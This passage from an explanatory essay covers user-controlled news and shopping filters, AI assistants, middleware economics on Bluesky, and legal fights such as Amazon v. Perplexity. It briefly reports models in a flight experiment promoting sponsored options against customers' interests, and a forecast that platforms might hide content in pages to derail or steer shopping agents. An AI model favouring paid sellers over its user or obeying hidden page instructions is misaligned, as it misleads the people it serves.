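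Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. The researchers asked seven people to judge whether samples of posts from the feeds matched the instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant and said that 7% should have been excluded. That is decent for a prototype, but a user who had banned distressing posts might still see some.

Most participants liked having the control. One said he could now like or repost something without worrying that the algorithm would send him more of it. Another, who had used older feed-building tools, got in five minutes what would previously have taken hours. But they differed in how much work they were willing to do afterwards:

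- Four put in considerable effort to improve their feeds and thought it was worth it.
- Five were satisfied with their first feed, made small changes and stopped.
- Six found their first feed disappointing, and either stopped using it or built a different one.

One participant wanted more control but added, "I also want to continue to be lazy", which probably describes most people. The 15 participants were likely keener than most, since all had volunteered, all but one were academics, and they were paid $50 for completing the interviews. If only four of them thought the extra work worthwhile, a tool that needs constant adjustment will struggle with the general public. The study was too small and too short to estimate how much.

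Plain language made it much easier to start, but it helped less with upkeep and didn't help people who couldn't say what they wanted. One participant kept seeing posts he disliked, which mentioned a handy tool without quite advertising it, and he never found the words to exclude them. Others were uncomfortable about what they would have to write. One wanted to see less of a war-like political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Another said that everyone builds an echo chamber by clicking, but that it "just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". This discomfort is mildly reassuring about the echo-chamber objection, because someone who has to write "no conservative news" at least knows she is filtering it out.

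An assistant could remove some of the upkeep. Bonsai's users had to leave Bluesky to change their settings, and several wanted to correct the feed in conversation while reading it, which is how people already use assistants. Other researchers are working on "teachable" feeds, which a person trains with examples and corrections instead of written rules. According to El Malki and colleagues, this research has found that people are most willing to give feedback when it takes little effort and clearly changes the results. Telling an assistant "less about celebrities, more about the council" takes little effort, and it would meet the second condition if the next morning's briefing were visibly different.

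Plain language will probably let more people control their filters, at least for the wishes they already have. The woman can ask for local reporters, but not for news about the drains, because she has never heard of the problem. Brown raises a similar worry about self-discovery, and describes a woman who began to think about her sexuality after a music service recommended playlists popular with gay women, which she would have been unlikely to request. Brown's solution is for the system to tell users what it has noticed and ask whether they want more of it. An assistant could do the same with news, for instance by telling the woman who asked for local reporters that several residents have complained about flooding and asking whether she wants to read about it.

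Bonsai's users also wanted to see more of the process. They could usually connect a post to one of their rules but often couldn't tell which source it had come from. One wanted to see how many posts the system started with and how many it kept, say 3,000 and 2,000, to understand what was being left out. Another wanted the code to be public so he could be sure the system wasn't tampering with his instructions, even though Bonsai was a noncommercial university project.

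### When the platform builds the controls

The large platforms have noticed the demand. After the Bonsai study, Meta announced more detailed topic controls for Threads and Instagram, and Elon Musk promised that X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. El Malki and colleagues think such features might turn into "user agency theatre", where a company points to controls that few people use and leaves the default feed unchanged.

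El Malki and colleagues cite figures that suggest why a company might avoid giving users this control. A group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. When Meta tried more chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. People might like a feed they designed themselves enough to stay longer than they would on a chronological one, but a company that earns money from attention would still take a considerable risk by making such a control prominent and easy to use. El Malki and colleagues also mention an argument that pursuing attention too aggressively can lose a company money, because people who regret the time they spend eventually quit.

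An assistant's provider faces a milder version of this conflict. Letting a user restrict her news to four sources costs the provider nothing and may even save it some computing, but it would lose income if it agreed never to show her anything a seller has paid for. Providers will therefore probably offer generous controls over tone, length and news topics, and be slower to offer controls over commercial content.

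### Agents that work only for the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar doubt that the market will produce loyal assistants if governments leave it alone. They distinguish platform agents from agent advocates. A platform agent belongs to a company that runs or hopes to run a platform, and it serves that company's business. An agent advocate serves only its user and runs on her own device or in a private cloud that the provider can't look into.

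An advocate would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. Today's platforms are more like matchmakers, who go between two sides and may profit from both, but platforms also write the rules under which the two sides meet. An advocate for the woman shopping for a heater might gather offers from several shops, remove the advertising and ignore each shop's own ranking. It could also tell her to seal her windows instead, since it would earn nothing from the sale of a heater.

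Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default. The platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Newer AI companies might end the platforms' dominance, but the paper argues that many of them would rather become platforms themselves. OpenAI has since moved quickly into advertising, which seems to support that prediction.

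To change course, they ask for three things:

- **Public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns.** A small company that builds its agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic depends on that company's goodwill. With an open-weight model it keeps a copy, and nobody can quietly alter the copy later.
- **Open standards for interoperability and safety.** Agents would carry credentials showing what they can do and who is responsible for them, and independent clearinghouses would watch their dealings with one another for fraud and collusion.
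- **Regulation that stops platforms from shutting competitors out.** Platforms might have to let outside agents use their services, and users would have the right to take their data elsewhere.

They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to guarantee that an agent stays loyal. The flight experiment supports this, since telling models to act only for the customer often wasn't enough. They also note that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and that convenience favours the platforms, whose chatbots hundreds of millions of people were already using even though alternatives existed.

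The hardest problem is that the incentives that corrupt platforms also apply to companies that run advocates. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents and that small companies will do it for them. An open model protects such a company from its supplier, but the company can still write new hidden instructions the day after it signs a deal with a heater manufacturer. The user would then have to notice the change and switch companies again.

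They reply to the sceptics that agents can escape network effects, because an agent can be useful to someone whose friends don't use it. That is a good reason to think a company could get an advocate started, but it gives little reason to think the advocate would stay loyal to its users once it had grown. They also argue, more modestly, that there is a spectrum between the two kinds of agent, and that moving some way towards advocates would be worthwhile even if nobody got all the way there. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on any company being incorruptible.

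### Does rivalry already protect users?

A more optimistic view is that people don't need a new kind of agent because they can already choose from several good assistants, some without ads. Providers are building tools to take each other's customers, as one would expect in a competitive market. Customers do switch. In March, DTI observed that people were choosing between AI services based on values more than performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news, while providers and internet commenters walked them through the transfer.

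This is the best evidence that assistants won't simply repeat the history of social media. OpenAI may put its ads below the answers partly because it fears losing many users in a week, though the company hasn't said so.

In these cases, people leave because of something they can see or read about. Users can see an ad, and a scandal makes the news, but the omission of the drains from a briefing is neither visible to the user nor reported. Competition can therefore make providers careful about what users are likely to notice while doing very little about the rest. It also does little if all the competitors share a fault, and every model in the flight experiment promoted the sponsored flight at least some of the time.

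Some of those models, though, recommended the sponsored flight about three times as often as others, which would give a traveller who knew the figures an excellent reason to prefer one model to another. If independent testers regularly published such figures for the assistants people actually use, people would have more than ads and scandals to go on when choosing one. Tech and Social Cohesion points to existing rankings of chatbots on child safety and well-being, but adds that they are of little use to people who can't switch assistants. Those who can switch still need such comparisons to know which assistant is better.

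Users also need another assistant to switch to. An assistant that takes no money from sellers puts pressure on the others only while it can stay in business without that money, and only among people who can afford it. A user might leave ChatGPT's free plan because of the ads, but ad-free providers have to cover the same computing costs without ad revenue.

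## Can an independent filter pay for itself?

A provider that takes no money from sellers still has to pay for computers, search results and staff. The companies in the Stanford proposal would have had the same problem, and Keller doubted that enough of them would appear unless they could make a profit. Their costs would have been high because a filter company has to obtain a platform's content and keep judging new material as people post it.

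### A platform's worth of posts

Hogg and colleagues described a small start-up that wants to replace the ranking on X (formerly Twitter) with its own. People post perhaps 500 million items there every day. The start-up would have to download them as they appeared, store them, and index them by topic, popularity and so on. Without the indexes, it couldn't select posts in the fraction of a second that users expect to wait for their feeds. Hogg and colleagues thought this was well beyond what a garage-sized company could afford by itself, and video would cost much more.

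X has an advantage here because it already has many users. Collecting and indexing the posts costs roughly the same for a thousand users as for ten million, so the cost per user falls as a company grows.

Judging the posts was expensive too, at least when people did most of it, but Keller noticed that much of the work would be the same for every filter. When a risqué Brazilian pop song goes viral, somebody has to translate the lyrics, but all the filter companies can use the same translation. The same is true of explaining Kurdish militants' slang or the political meaning of shirt colours in Thailand. She imagined a shared database in which a company could look up a post, read the background, and decide for itself whether to show it.

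Nobody had built such a database, and Keller saw why it would be difficult. It would never be finished, and facts are hard to separate from judgements, since labelling a phrase a militant slogan partly determines what a filter will do with it. If the large platforms supplied most of the entries, people could choose among many filters and still get the platforms' opinions from all of them.

The Internet Content Rating Association tried something similar in the early 2000s. It wanted people to control what they saw through their browser settings, with help from organisations they trusted. Under its plan, a churchgoer could subscribe to her church's list of sites to block. Someone else could block most sexual content but add a list from Planned Parenthood so that health information still got through. The outside organisations never took part. Assessing websites was hard and thankless, even on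 the much smaller web of that time, and the association offered them no way to earn money from it.

### Cheaper designs

Hogg and colleagues suggested several ways to cut most of each filter company's costs. The most promising is a shared index, in which a few large services collect and catalogue posts for many small filters to use. Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, works roughly this way. Services called AppViews gather and index the network's data, and Bluesky's apps get posts from them. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), users can choose among many independent feeds and labelling services without any change to the platform or its data.

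The start-up could also send its filter to X, which would run it in a sealed-off area using X's own computers and indexes. This would remove most of the start-up's initial costs. It would also help with Keller's worry about friends' private posts, because the start-up would never receive them. But X would in effect have to provide cloud computing to its own competitors, and Hogg and colleagues thought a platform was unlikely to pay for that without a share of the revenue or a legal requirement. The start-up would also have to trust X to run the program properly.

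Some useful filters cost much less to run. A company can cover only a short list of accounts, or it can reorder the posts that the platform has already sent to the user's app. Hiding and labelling posts is also cheap, because the company only has to check the few that are about to appear. But a filter that only reorders what it receives can't bring back anything the platform left out.

Assistants usually combine these designs. When the woman asks about the housing vote, her assistant searches someone else's index and reads only a few results. An assistant's provider could also run an outsider's filter on its own computers. A consumer group might write a rule for ranking heaters by running cost, and a large provider might run it inside its own assistant without telling the group anything about her flat. She would still depend on the provider to apply the rule to every heater it found.

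### Who makes filters when anyone can?

Bluesky has let anyone publish a custom feed since 2023, which makes it the best available test of whether people will build independent filters. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted more than 40,000 feeds and found that community-run labelling services were issuing most of the network's labels two months after Bluesky introduced them. By 2026 there were over 100,000 feeds for about 45 million users.

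*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 people who make these feeds and two developers of feed-making tools, along with data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 people. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has saved a feed, so the study estimates subscriber numbers from likes.

About 44% of feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3 likes, and more than three quarters had ten or fewer. Only 121 feeds had over 1,000, and the most-liked had 50,757.

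The feeds were mostly simple. Of the 24 makers, 21 used ready-made tools, and nearly all the feeds worked by matching keywords or hashtags. Some makers admitted they didn't really understand the search patterns they had written, so they changed them as little as possible. Others went further. One ran a news feed that accepted posts only from a list of verified news organisations, and another favoured artists with few followers. Three built their own software, and one of their feeds had served a million people at once during major events.

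Zhou and colleagues divide the makers into two groups. Some provide a utility. They set up a feed on a subject, leave it running, and judge it by whether it finds good posts. Others look after a community, where they welcome newcomers, remove spam and settle arguments. One compared the job to being the librarian behind the desk. Feeds whose makers posted in them had a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies per post, against 1.6 for other feeds, although a popular maker may have brought an audience along. In two thirds of all feeds, the maker had written none of the latest posts (up to 500 per feed).

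People do this work unpaid in large part because of the community around it, and a personal assistant has no such community. A volunteer may spend her evenings maintaining a feed where fans of a board game meet, but she is probably less likely to maintain a stranger's private news briefing.

The makers also lack data. Bluesky's Discover feed can learn from what people click on and view, while most makers see only likes, replies and how often someone opened the feed. Users seldom tell them anything, partly because a feed has no built-in way to message its maker. Bluesky recently began sharing more detailed records, which the maker of one personalised feed said allowed "real recommendation work". One of the tool developers would rather nobody collected such records, fearing they would end up being used for personalised ads. An assistant needs these records less, because people tell it what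 they want and complain when they don't get it.

As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. They take this as a sign that even an open system ends up with the same kind of algorithm the platforms use. The feed's popularity also suggests that an outsider can compete with a platform at personalisation, which many people doubted in 2021.

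### Who pays for the feeds?

Makers mostly support independent filters with their own time and sometimes their own money. Bluesky Feed Creator, one of the tools they use, is free for basic feeds, charges for advanced features, and inserts an advertisement for itself after every 100 posts. Some makers ask for donations to cover the fee and say they keep none of the money. They also do their own marketing. One sent thousands of messages telling fans of a game that feeds existed, and admitted that this couldn't go on.

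The toolmakers have larger bills. One of them hosts thousands of feeds, and about 150 donors used to cover most of his server costs. Bluesky once gave him a $1,000 grant, which lasted a couple of months. Then growth around the US elections raised his costs until the donations no longer covered them. When Zhou and colleagues spoke to him, he was considering turning his hobby into a full-time job.

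At least one feed has made money from advertising. The maker of the news feed with the list of verified organisations, which is among the largest feeds on Bluesky, sells ads through a marketplace run by Graze, another feed-building tool, and approves each one himself. About 2% of the posts are ads, and every ad carries a hashtag that users can mute. He estimated that he had earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, and he gave about half of it to projects that develop Bluesky's protocol. The feed has more than 10,000 likes, so if each like represents a subscriber, he earned at most about 30 cents per subscriber.

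The makers disagreed about whether anyone should earn money this way. Many accepted payments that covered costs but disliked profiting from other people's posts, especially artwork. One maker of an art feed thought that whoever builds and maintains a feed has a right to ask for a little money, and pointed out that the advertisers were mostly independent authors and artists spending $20. Another said most feeds would never earn much, because if a feed only matches hashtags and its maker adds advertising, "people will just build the same feed themselves, ad-free."

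Easy copying makes it hard to overcharge users for a filter, but it also discourages people from putting serious work into building one. Hallinan, Rothenstein and John (2025), in *Stuck in the middleware with you*, found plenty of people on Bluesky offering feeds, moderation lists and labels, but very little demand for them. They concluded that middleware would need much better ways of making money to become an ordinary market. Communities could support it instead, but such support is very hard to scale up.

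The Content Rating Association had too few curators. Bluesky has tens of thousands, but too few people use their feeds. This may be partly because of where Bluesky puts the feeds. Several makers complained that it does little to tell new users about them, and one said that a new account still sees the same top feeds as two years ago. But Hallinan and colleagues measured demand on a network whose owner supports middleware, and attracting users would probably be harder on a platform whose owner supports it less.

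### What it costs a language model to judge posts

A language model can now do much of the judging that Keller expected people to do. Companies charge for this by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. On OpenAI's public price list for developers, GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its current main models, costs $0.10 per million tokens it reads, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2.

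The table below gives illustrative figures, not measurements. It assumes 150 tokens for each post and the information about it, and a 30-day month. A keen user's filter might consider 2,000 posts a day, or 9 million tokens a month. Processing all 500 million daily posts on X would take 2.25 trillion tokens a month.

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Luna, per month | GPT-6.1 Sol, per month |
|---|---|---|
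| One user's 2,000 posts a day | $0.90 | $18 |
| All 500 million posts a day | $225,000 | $4.5 million |
| All posts, divided among 10,000 users | $22.50 each | $450 each |
| All posts, divided among 1 million users | $0.23 each | $4.50 each |

The figures leave out the cost of the model's output. If the model wrote five tokens to score each post, the cost would rise by about a sixth, and a model that reasoned at length about every post would cost far more. The figures also leave out the cost of getting the posts.

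Model prices have fallen quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens, three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Before that cut, reading one user's posts for a month would have cost about $9. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* promoted the cheaper model for high-volume work, and reading 2,000 posts a day fits that description.

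A small company can afford the 90 cents a month it costs to judge the posts one person might see. Judging every post still has economies of scale. Reading all of X costs as much as reading 2,000 posts a day separately for each of 250,000 users, so a company with fewer users would save money by reading only what each of them needs. A larger company could read every post once and share the results, but those would be general labels, such as "local politics" or "probably spam", and checking posts against one user's own rules would cost extra.

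A filter that many people share is cheaper still. Judging the 2,000 posts a day that a feed considers costs 90 cents a month, whether the feed has three subscribers or 50,000. The maker of the Bluesky news feed could replace his list of organisations with a model's judgement for about $11 a year. For shared filters like these, which resemble a newspaper more than a personal assistant, the cost of judging content is hardly an obstacle any more.

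Language models also do much of what Keller wanted from her shared database. They can translate the Brazilian song and usually explain the shirt colours, though they have to look up slang that appeared this morning. But her worry about uniform opinions remains. If hundreds of small filters all rely on Luna, they may share its blind spots. Even models from different companies share some biases, such as a preference for well-known brands.

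### What it costs to search

The woman wants answers to questions as well as a sorted feed, and her assistant has to search the web to answer them. If she asks ten questions a day and the assistant runs two searches for each, it runs 600 searches a month. OpenAI charges developers $10 per thousand searches, so hers would cost $6 a month. In May 2026 Google charged $14 per thousand after a free allowance, and at that rate they would cost $8.40.

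If the assistant also reads eight 2,000-token articles for every question, the reading costs 48 cents a month with Luna. Searching costs more than twelve times as much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card*, which sets prices for large business customers, also lists these rates for searching and reading.

The Stanford group and its critics worried about the cost of judging enormous amounts of material. A small assistant company can now do that cheaply, and its largest expense is renting someone else's search index. The companies that rent out these indexes also run their own assistants. They can change the price and rank the results, and a small company paying $10 per thousand searches gets no right to inspect how they are ranked.

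### Can a user run the filter herself?

A filter company that builds on another company's model can lose access to tools its product needs. For example, OpenAI used to let outside companies fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the companies' own examples. A filter company could have used this to teach a model its standards for reliable news. OpenAI is now closing the service. New customers can't use it, and existing customers' fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI may have good reasons, but a filter company that relied on the service will have to rebuild its product.

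Open-weight models remove most of this risk, because a company keeps its own copy. Several hosting companies can also run the same model and compete on price. LM Market Cap's *OpenAI API pricing* lists OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, at $0.03 per million tokens, which would reduce the cost of reading the woman's feed to 27 cents a month. Small models make more mistakes, so she might miss some good posts.

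She could also run a small model, such as Google's Gemma 3 4B, on her own laptop and pay only for the electricity. (LM Market Cap's *Google AI pricing* lists the cost of renting it from a hosting company as $0.04 per million tokens.) If the laptop processed 500 tokens a second, it would get through a day's 2,000 posts in ten minutes. No company would see what she had filtered out or be able to secretly add instructions to the model.

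This comes closest to a filter that she alone controls, and it might work well for sorting posts she has already received. It is less useful for answering her questions, because her laptop doesn't contain an index of the web. For the housing vote, it would have to send its queries to a search company, which could see them and would decide which results to return. She could avoid that by giving it a fixed list of sources, such as the council's website and a few newspapers, but then she would have to know in advance where the story about the drains was likely to appear. The model would also keep whatever tendencies its developer had trained into it.

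Somebody still has to write the program around the model and fix it when a website changes. A user who installs a ready-made program that updates automatically is again trusting its maker, although an expert could inspect the code if the maker published it.

### Four ways to pay

To break even on the woman's ten questions a day, an independent assistant would have to earn about $6.50 a month from her, plus her share of the company's other costs. The $6.50 covers $6 for searches, 48 cents for reading, and about 8 cents for writing 300 answers of 500 tokens each. If staff and everything else cost $50,000 a month, her share would be $5 with 10,000 users, for a total of about $11.50. Her share would be 5 cents with a million users and $50 with 1,000, so the company's first year, when it would have few users, would be the most dangerous.

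**Subscriptions** could cover this at $12 a month once the company had 10,000 users as demanding as she is, and most would ask fewer questions. Finding that many subscribers would be difficult. Hogg and colleagues observe that most people rarely change their default settings, and that the customers most willing to pay for filters have had a pressing problem, such as harassment or spam. A user whose free assistant leaves out the drains doesn't know that she has a problem. Charging by the question would suit light users, but people tend to dislike watching charges add up. Hogg and colleagues also mention charging users less when they supply useful corrections.

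**Advertising** would not cover the cost at present rates. The Bluesky news feed earned at most 30 cents per subscriber in a year, and ChatGPT's advertising brings in less than a dollar per user, while the woman's assistant would cost $78. A large provider presumably pays less for each search and has other income, so it can afford to wait for ads to become profitable, but a small one can't. Advertising suits shared feeds much better because their costs don't grow with each reader. But a company that sells ads to the sellers it ranks is no longer independent, and even the Bluesky feed's maker, who runs few ads and makes them easy to hide, can do so only because he doesn't need the money.

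Donations have a similar limit. If one user in a hundred gave money, each donor would have to pay $650 a month to support a hundred people like the woman. One generous subscriber is enough to fund a shared feed that costs 90 cents a month to judge. Donations could also pay for free software for people's own laptops, because the users supply the computers. Volunteers have kept Linux and Wikipedia going for decades, though Hogg and colleagues warn that relying on volunteers gets harder as a project grows.

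Public or charitable funding has paid for several experiments, including Gobo, a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that lets people adjust their own social media feeds. Rich individuals have also funded projects. Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, was an early backer of Bluesky, and the billionaire Frank McCourt supports another open protocol. Hogg and colleagues worry about giving such people influence over public debate, but think their money can get a service started if the service then becomes independent. They advise non-profit projects to seek several sources of money, because any one may end.

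A government that paid for news filters would invite suspicion that it was choosing the news. It might do more good by paying for a search index that every filter could use, since search is the largest cost in the woman's bill and the one a small company can do least to reduce. Such an index would still need rules about what to include, and a bad decision there would affect every filter. But if searches cost a tenth of today's price, an independent assistant would cost her about $1.15 a month before staff costs, which far more people could afford.

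### Would the sellers of filters repeat the platforms' faults?

Hogg and colleagues warn that middleware might develop as social media did. If it became a significant "source of eyeballs" and most people didn't seek out a filter, the market might reward the companies that found customers most cheaply, made the most addictive products and earned the most from each person. Users would then have replaced one company competing for their attention with another.

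Bluesky offers little evidence for this warning so far, but mainly because there is so little attention to sell. One maker of a small feed told Zhou and colleagues that he wasn't trying to optimise for growth and didn't much care about his statistics. People who expect to earn nothing have no reason to keep anyone scrolling, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a company with investors would behave. The For You feed's success suggests that many users like a feed that learns from their behaviour, and a company could exploit that.

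The danger depends on who pays the company, as Maréchal argued about middleware. The woman's bill of $6.50 for 300 questions suggests that each question costs an assistant company roughly 2 cents. Under a flat fee, each extra question loses the company that much, so it has no reason to keep her talking. If advertisers pay, the company gains from every question that brings in more than 2 cents, so it has a motive to prolong the conversation. Requiring filters to be independent of platforms would not remove that motive.

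A filter's owner can also change what it does, or sell it to someone who will. One Bluesky maker turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of subscribers still had it pinned. Another pointed out that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to push their own agenda without anyone knowing. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users examples of the posts a feed includes and leaves out, so that they can notice a change without spammers learning the exact rules. A change in an assistant's filter would be harder to notice because each user gets different answers. A company that can't cover its costs is also the most likely to sell. Hogg and colleagues list cooperatives among the ways to organise a filter company, and a cooperative might offer some protection because its users would own it and could refuse to sell.

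Even a filter with paying customers can close for reasons that have little to do with its costs. Block Party offered free and paid versions of a tool that shielded people from harassment on Twitter, but had to shut the tool down when it lost access to Twitter's API.

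## Will platforms let a user's own assistant in?

Block Party used Twitter's official interface, which Twitter could withdraw at any time. An assistant can instead reach a platform's content through the user's own browser, where she has already logged in, or by searching copies of the platform's pages that its provider has made with a crawler.

Copying works only for pages that anyone can see. A website lists the crawlers it doesn't want in a public file called robots.txt. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added two OpenAI crawlers to its list, one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question and one that supplies OpenAI's search engine. OpenAI estimated that the two helped answer around 50 million shopping questions a day. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't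 legally binding. A crawler can therefore ignore it. If OpenAI's crawlers obey it, and only Amazon sells the heater that is cheapest to run, ChatGPT may never mention that heater.

An assistant in the user's browser can see whatever she can see, including her past orders. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has such an assistant. If she asks the assistant to find a heater on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon's computers communicate only with the browser on her computer, so the visit can look like an ordinary customer's.

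Platforms have some defence against each method, though charging for access is difficult unless the provider agrees to pay.

| Way in | Block | Charge | Degrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official interface (API) | Refuse or withdraw permission | Set a fee for each request | Limit requests or leave out some data |
| The user's logged-in browser | Detect the assistant, close the user's account or sue the provider | Negotiate a share of sales | Add pop-ups, extra checks or page elements that confuse software |
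| Copied pages | List the crawler in robots.txt, or put pages behind a login | Sell a licence | Show crawlers old or partial pages |

### Why a platform would want to keep assistants out

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, argue that the largest platforms have a strong business reason to resist outside AI agents. The paper defines a superplatform as the main gateway to many other companies' goods or information, as Google is for web search and Amazon for shopping. Such a platform earns money by controlling what people see and learns from watching what they do, and an outside agent threatens both.

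When the woman shops on Amazon herself, she scrolls past sponsored heaters, and Amazon can record which ones she looked at and rejected. If her assistant does the shopping, it may ignore the sponsored results, and Amazon learns only what the assistant clicked on. Amazon still sells her a heater, though. A social network funded by advertising has no such sale, so the argument fits Facebook better than Amazon.

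Lin and colleagues consider three responses. A platform can build its own agent, but people whose tasks span several services will still want an outside one, since Uber's agent, for example, can't buy a heater. It can charge steep fees for its API, as Google, X and Reddit have done, but an agent that reads the screen and clicks like a person doesn't need the API. Or it could sabotage outside agents by hiding something in its pages that software detects but people overlook, perhaps in a background image or the text of a user agreement. This might keep the agent scrolling uselessly until the user gave up and did the shopping herself, or steer it towards a promoted product.

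Sabotage would be hard to do well. The platform doesn't know which model an agent uses or what the user asked for. It also can't reliably tell agents from people, so everybody would get the altered page. A trick strong enough to fool many different agents might be obvious to customers. Lin and colleagues forecast sabotage but do not endorse it. Their examples of successful attacks on agents come from security research, not from platforms.

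The paper's title also overstates its argument. Lin and colleagues accept that an agent could find a product and hand the purchase to the platform's checkout, which might benefit both companies. They call sabotage "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one". Whether a platform resists depends on what it would be paid for cooperating and what the law lets it do.

Lin and colleagues' warning about agent providers seems at least as important. Once people rely on an agent to choose for them, sellers can pay the agent's provider for a prominent place instead of paying the platform. The provider also collects records of what users accept and reject, which help it improve its agent and keep its position. Lin and colleagues conclude that neither platforms nor agent providers should be presumed to serve users' interests. If Amazon had to admit every assistant, the woman would escape Amazon's ranking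 of heaters, but her assistant's provider might sell places in its own ranking.

### Facebook and the tools it stopped

US law on outside assistants grew out of disputes about much simpler software. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting others, and the promotion caused messages to go to their friends within Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and when Power continued, Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. Keller wrote that Facebook "sued this service out of existence." In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable. Users had agreed to the promotion, but their agreement did not protect Power once Facebook had refused.

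In 2020, election researchers at New York University gave volunteers a browser extension that reported the campaign ads they were shown on Facebook. Facebook threatened to block the researchers because the tool could also access posts by the volunteers' friends. In August 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it had to protect privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

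Unfollow Everything was closer to a user-controlled filter. Louis Barclay, a British developer, built a browser extension that unfollowed all of a user's friends, groups and pages at once. The user stayed friends with everyone but had an empty feed, and could choose which of them to follow again. In 2021 Facebook threatened Barclay with legal action and banned him, and he withdrew the tool.

Ethan Zuckerman, whose work on middleware is discussed above, wanted to release a new version of the tool. In 2024 he asked a federal court in California to declare in advance that Meta, Facebook's owner, could not lawfully stop him. Section 230 shields online services from many lawsuits, and he relied on a part of it that protects people who supply tools for blocking objectionable material. The judge dismissed the case that November because he hadn't built the tool yet. After the ruling, small developers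 may have to risk a lawsuit from Meta to find out whether they would win it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's shop. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed the assistant, so Amazon couldn't easily block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to get past the barrier.

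Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge, who had called it a close decision, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit put that order on hold, then cancelled it on 4 August in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

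The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court has said that access means entering the system itself. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities against liability, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, had warned that the same interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

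Power Ventures had lost in the same court ten years earlier. Smith explained that the court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether Power had permission. Perplexity preferred to compare itself with BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users. A district court had declined to hold BrandTotal liable for that in 2022. Smith thought neither case was a perfect match, since Comet's assistant does more than record.

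The opinion applies only to Comet as the court papers described it, and leaves open whether a company with more control over its assistant might count as entering a website. An assistant that browsed from its provider's computers would look somewhat more like Power Ventures. That could be a problem for the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues want, because some of them would run in a private cloud rather than on the user's device.

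The court also noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the judges to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), and on 10 September the court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling rested on an agreed account of how Comet works, so a different account could reopen the question of access.

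The evening before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Under hacking law, Amazon had to argue about what Perplexity did, but its contract with customers lets it act against them too. The woman probably needn't fear prosecution for using an assistant like Comet, but Amazon could close her account. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

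Meta has also shut out rival assistants. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said the chatbots put a heavy load on a system meant for companies to talk to their customers. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated.

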